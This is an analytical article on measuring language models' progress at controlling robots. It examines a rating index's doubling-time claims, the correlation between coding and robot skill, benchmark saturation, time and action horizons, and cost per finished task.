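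Odds of 100 to 1 mean that GPT-6.2 Astra should almost always score higher than π0 on a benchmark, not that it succeeds at 99% of tasks. On the leaderboard of RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from Nvidia, π0 completed only 3% of its attempts: 27 of 420 in one group of tasks, 16 of 840 in another and 1 of 220 in a third. A system that completed 10% of the attempts in each group would outscore π0 in all three but still fail too often to be useful in a kitchen.

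The odds also keep growing after comparison with π0 has stopped being informative. A system with odds of 20 to 1 outscores π0 95% of the time, compared with 98% at 50 to 1 and 99% at 100 to 1. Measuring the difference between the last two directly would take hundreds of comparisons. The rating instead multiplies odds along a chain. If one system has odds of 10 to 1 against a second, which has odds of 10 to 1 against π0, the formula gives the first system odds of 100 to 1 against π0. This works only if strength on one benchmark carries over to the others.

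For the same reason, the ninefold rise in "relative capabilities" that Playground reports for the past three months does not mean that robots became nine times as capable. The leader gained about 380 rating points in those three months, roughly two and a half times the gain of about 150 in the year before.

The rise from 25% to 43% is better evidence because it counts tasks that a system completes reliably. But the measure uses a threshold, so a task that goes from 78% to 81% counts as much as one that goes from 10% to 100%, and several tasks just below the threshold can cross it at the same time.

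### Two releases in eight days

The five-week doubling time comes from a smooth curve that Playground fitted to very uneven data. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together raised the top rating by 281 points within eight days in November. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 317 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. The top rating therefore rose only 36 points in the roughly nine weeks between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. At that rate, doubling the odds would take more than seven months.

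The earlier trend also depends on its start date. Playground reports a 2.4-fold rise over the year to August 2026, or a doubling about every nine and a half months rather than every five.

A jump of this kind can be a one-time gain, the beginning of a faster trend, or both. Epoch AI examined these possibilities for general AI capabilities after developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found both a jump and a trend two to three times as fast, but several other curves fitted the data about as well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. Playground provides far less evidence, because its data cover under three months and two releases account for most of the rise.

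The jump itself is probably real. Artificial Analysis's humanoid results, published after Playground had calculated the ratings, also rank the same two models highest, each far ahead of its predecessor. Playground reports that dedicated robot models still follow the slower trend, so the acceleration is limited to language models that control robots through code.

### What the one-year projection assumes

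The best language model now finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in Robocurve's RoboDojo-RC. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground projects that after a year of progress at the five-week pace, the best model would finish nine in ten, and each finished task would take 3 minutes and cost $12. After a year at the two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter.

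Each attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a finished task takes ten attempts on average, but if nine in ten succeed, it takes only 1.1. The time and cost per finished task would fall solely because the success rate rose, without the robot moving any faster.

Projecting success rates is a bolder step. If the rating odds against π0 double every five weeks, they double 10.4 times in a year and grow more than a thousandfold. Playground's projection raises the odds of finishing a hard task from 1:9 to 9:1, or 81-fold. Each doubling of the rating odds would therefore multiply the odds of finishing a hard task by about 1.5, and the slower projection implies nearly the same factor. The next table applies this factor to other rates of progress.

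| Time for the rating odds to double | Hardest tasks finished after a year | Model cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 90% | 13 dollars |
| 10 weeks | 50% | 23 dollars |
| 5 months | 23% | 49 dollars |
| 9.5 months (the year to August 2026) | 16% | 72 dollars |

The projection is thus very sensitive to the doubling time, which depends mainly on two releases. It also assumes that gains keep carrying over to the hardest tasks at the same rate. They may not, because some failures are caused by the gripper or arm, and a better model can't fix those. Nine in ten is possible, but little evidence supports it. New ratings will soon help show whether the pace holds. If it does, the leader should rate about 2290 by late January 2027, compared with about 2105 on the five-month trend.

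### Does coding skill predict robot skill?

If language models that are better at coding are also better at robot tasks, the many existing coding tests could stand in for scarce robot trials. Playground compared the two skills across 21 models and found a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Part of this correlation may arise because newer models tend to be better at most things.

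Playground then fitted a trend to the 13 models released before October. These models typically rate within 90 to 160 points of the value predicted from their coding scores, while GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above it, which corresponds to ninefold odds. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above the trend and GPT-6.2 Sol is 237 above, though Sol's rating comes from a single robot benchmark. After also adjusting for a general intelligence index, GPT-6.2 Astra is still 362 points above the trend and Fable 5.2 is 186 above.

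A model's coding can also improve without its robot rating rising much. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose less, from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose by 317 points. Earlier in the year, the best model in CaP-X was a Google Gemini model, and Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* suggests that Google's emphasis on training with images and other media may be the reason.

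However, percentiles may exaggerate the excess, because a model near the top of a coding ranking can rise only a few places even if its programs improve a great deal. Coding scores were a useful rough guide to robot skill until September 2026, but they badly underestimated the robot skill of the two models that matter most for the claim of acceleration.

### Robot training or general scaling

Playground suggests that laboratories have begun to tune their models specifically for robots, but acknowledges that public results cannot establish the cause. In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues had instead attributed Claude's progress with the robot dog to much more general scaling, rather than a concerted effort to improve its robotics skills.

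Both statements can be true because they concern different models. Ilie and colleagues were explaining the progress from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7, while Playground's excess appears mainly in models released in November. Anthropic could have changed its training in between.

OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra also fits the explanation that progress comes from general scaling. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that OpenAI has dissolved its robotics team. At the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers expected to build robot control on video models such as Sora, but then found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs and had already dropped other projects, so the reorganisation is only weak evidence that general models are enough for robot control. Its robotics researchers now work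 within the main research group, which will make it harder for outsiders to separate the effects of robot training from general progress in later models.

A third possibility is that robot control improves through better spatial reasoning. Understanding Robots links GPT-6 Astra's skill with robots to a jump in spatial reasoning, which was also visible when Astra built 3D models of a house and a car transmission. Training for computer use or 3D design could improve robot control without any robot data. In a test that adjusts only for coding and general intelligence, that improvement would appear as an unexplained excess, as would gains from a better harness.

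Developers could settle much of this by disclosing how much robot data and robot simulation they use in training. The cleanest experiment would compare two versions of a model that differ only in that training. Outsiders could test models on new, unpublished tasks with an unfamiliar robot. If the November models kept their lead there, a general gain in spatial skill would be a more likely explanation than tuning for familiar robots and benchmarks. Tuning would be the better explanation if the lead shrank to what their coding scores predict.

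### When a test is used up

A test stops measuring progress when the best models approach its ceiling. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 98% of EmbedGym's tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 97% on the easiest third of RoboDojo-RC. The same is true of individual tasks. In the humanoid tests by Artificial Analysis, all nine models earned full marks for crossing a warehouse, so that task could not distinguish them. Tasks that are far too hard are also of little use. No model put a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes reached the rack in 90 dishwasher trials.

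When a new test replaces a saturated one, its scores aren't directly comparable with the old scores. Nvidia built RoboLab so that users can generate new tasks quickly, which keeps it difficult, but a 60% score on next year's tasks may represent more skill than 70% on this year's. Evaluators can link the two scales by running several of the same models on both versions. An index such as Playground's can link scores across benchmarks in the same way, as long as enough models appear on both the old and new ones.

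Removing the ceiling on scores is not enough to measure progress if it is unclear what the extra points mean for the robot's movement, as in Anthropic's quadruped test.

### Time horizons for physical tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids a fixed ceiling in its software evaluations by measuring a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An equivalent for robots would be attractive because "tasks that take a person ten minutes" is easier to understand than a score of 2051 points.

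In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR tried to extend the measure to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months at the time. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system, the clearest physical case, was doubling about every 20 months. METR converted the average distance that drivers reported between disengagements (moments when a person takes over) into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures come at a constant rate, half of all drives last at least ln 2 (about 0.69) times the average interval, so a car that averages 60 minutes between disengagements has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

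The estimate is rough and now dated. Owners may use the system only where they expect it to work. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but could not get the necessary data.

METR included RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and used the length of the supplied demonstrations as the time a person would need. But those lengths reflect how long the simulated arm took to move, and a person might do the same job much faster. METR also lacked success rates for the individual tasks, so it couldn't check whether the longer ones were harder.

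A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. METR treated the measure as unreliable when, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Questions about videos fell below this threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of them correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of half an hour to an hour, so its "horizon" would lie beyond 1,000 minutes. Robot tasks may well fall below the threshold too. A person takes longer to cross a warehouse than to drop a shirt into a washing machine, yet all nine humanoid controllers crossed the warehouse and none got the shirt into the machine.

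The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons to vary greatly between fields. The estimates are imprecise even for these tasks. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The range was this wide partly because too few of the tasks were hard enough for the model.

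Robot tasks may be better measured in actions than in minutes. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* describes LADDER, a benchmark that measures success by the number of consecutive actions a task requires. On tasks that require eight to ten actions, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, succeed only about a third of the time. One of the leading specialised robot models can move a single object but almost never completes five or more actions in a row.

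These results allow a rough estimate of a model's "action horizon", the task length at which it would succeed half the time. If a task has nine actions, each independent and equally likely to succeed, an overall success rate of one third implies a success rate of (1/3)^(1/9), or about 88.5%, per action. The model's action horizon would then be between five and six actions. To double it, the model would have to cut its failure rate per action from 11.5% to about 6%. Real actions are less uniform, since a dropped cup can block everything after it, while an agent that notices a poor grip may recover. The measure is still easy to understand. The benchmark's makers plan to add new models, though a full evaluation takes nearly 2,000 trials and costs about 8,000 dollars for one of the more expensive models.

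### Four measures worth repeating

Connecting to an unknown device is easy to test and judge, and the robot dog trials already provide two data points, Opus 4.1's failure in 2025 and Opus 4.7's success in 2026. In Cuarto Poder's account, people spent several hours trying to connect and calibrate a low-cost robot arm, and nearly destroyed its motors with the wrong settings, before a coding agent set up the connection and calibrated the joints. A useful series of tests would need to use devices too new to appear in the models' training data, rerun older models on each new set of devices, and count damaged hardware as a failure.

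The most informative measure is probably how precisely an agent corrects its actions from feedback, because so many agents fail once they touch an object. Ilie and colleagues say they will watch for a model that returns the beach ball as quickly and reliably as it completes the other tasks. Playground reports no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds in three months. The rise is striking, but it has the same weakness as the other odds. A test must also require the skill it is meant to measure. Every humanoid that got a box onto the shelf pressed it between its palms, so its score rose without it grasping anything with its fingers.

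Success without resets is closer to real use than success after unlimited practice. The Embodied First Exam measured both for the same agents, and repeating it on later models would show whether the gap between the two is closing. Adding fragile objects would make the test stricter. When Artificial Analysis told nine models that a dish could break, seven of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, still broke it at least once.

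Time and cost per finished task matter most to anyone who would pay for the work, and unlike success rates, neither has a ceiling at 100%. In an Nvidia test on RoboLab, reported by unwire.hk, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts in a continuous Codex session and in 66.3% when it chose each action directly. The Codex sessions cost $36.40 per success, compared with $1.96 for direct control. Per hundred attempts, that is about $2,720 against $130, so each additional success cost roughly $300. A series that recorded only the best success rate would count the more expensive method as progress. A series that tracks cost should report tokens and minutes as well as dollars, because dollar figures also change with OpenAI's prices.
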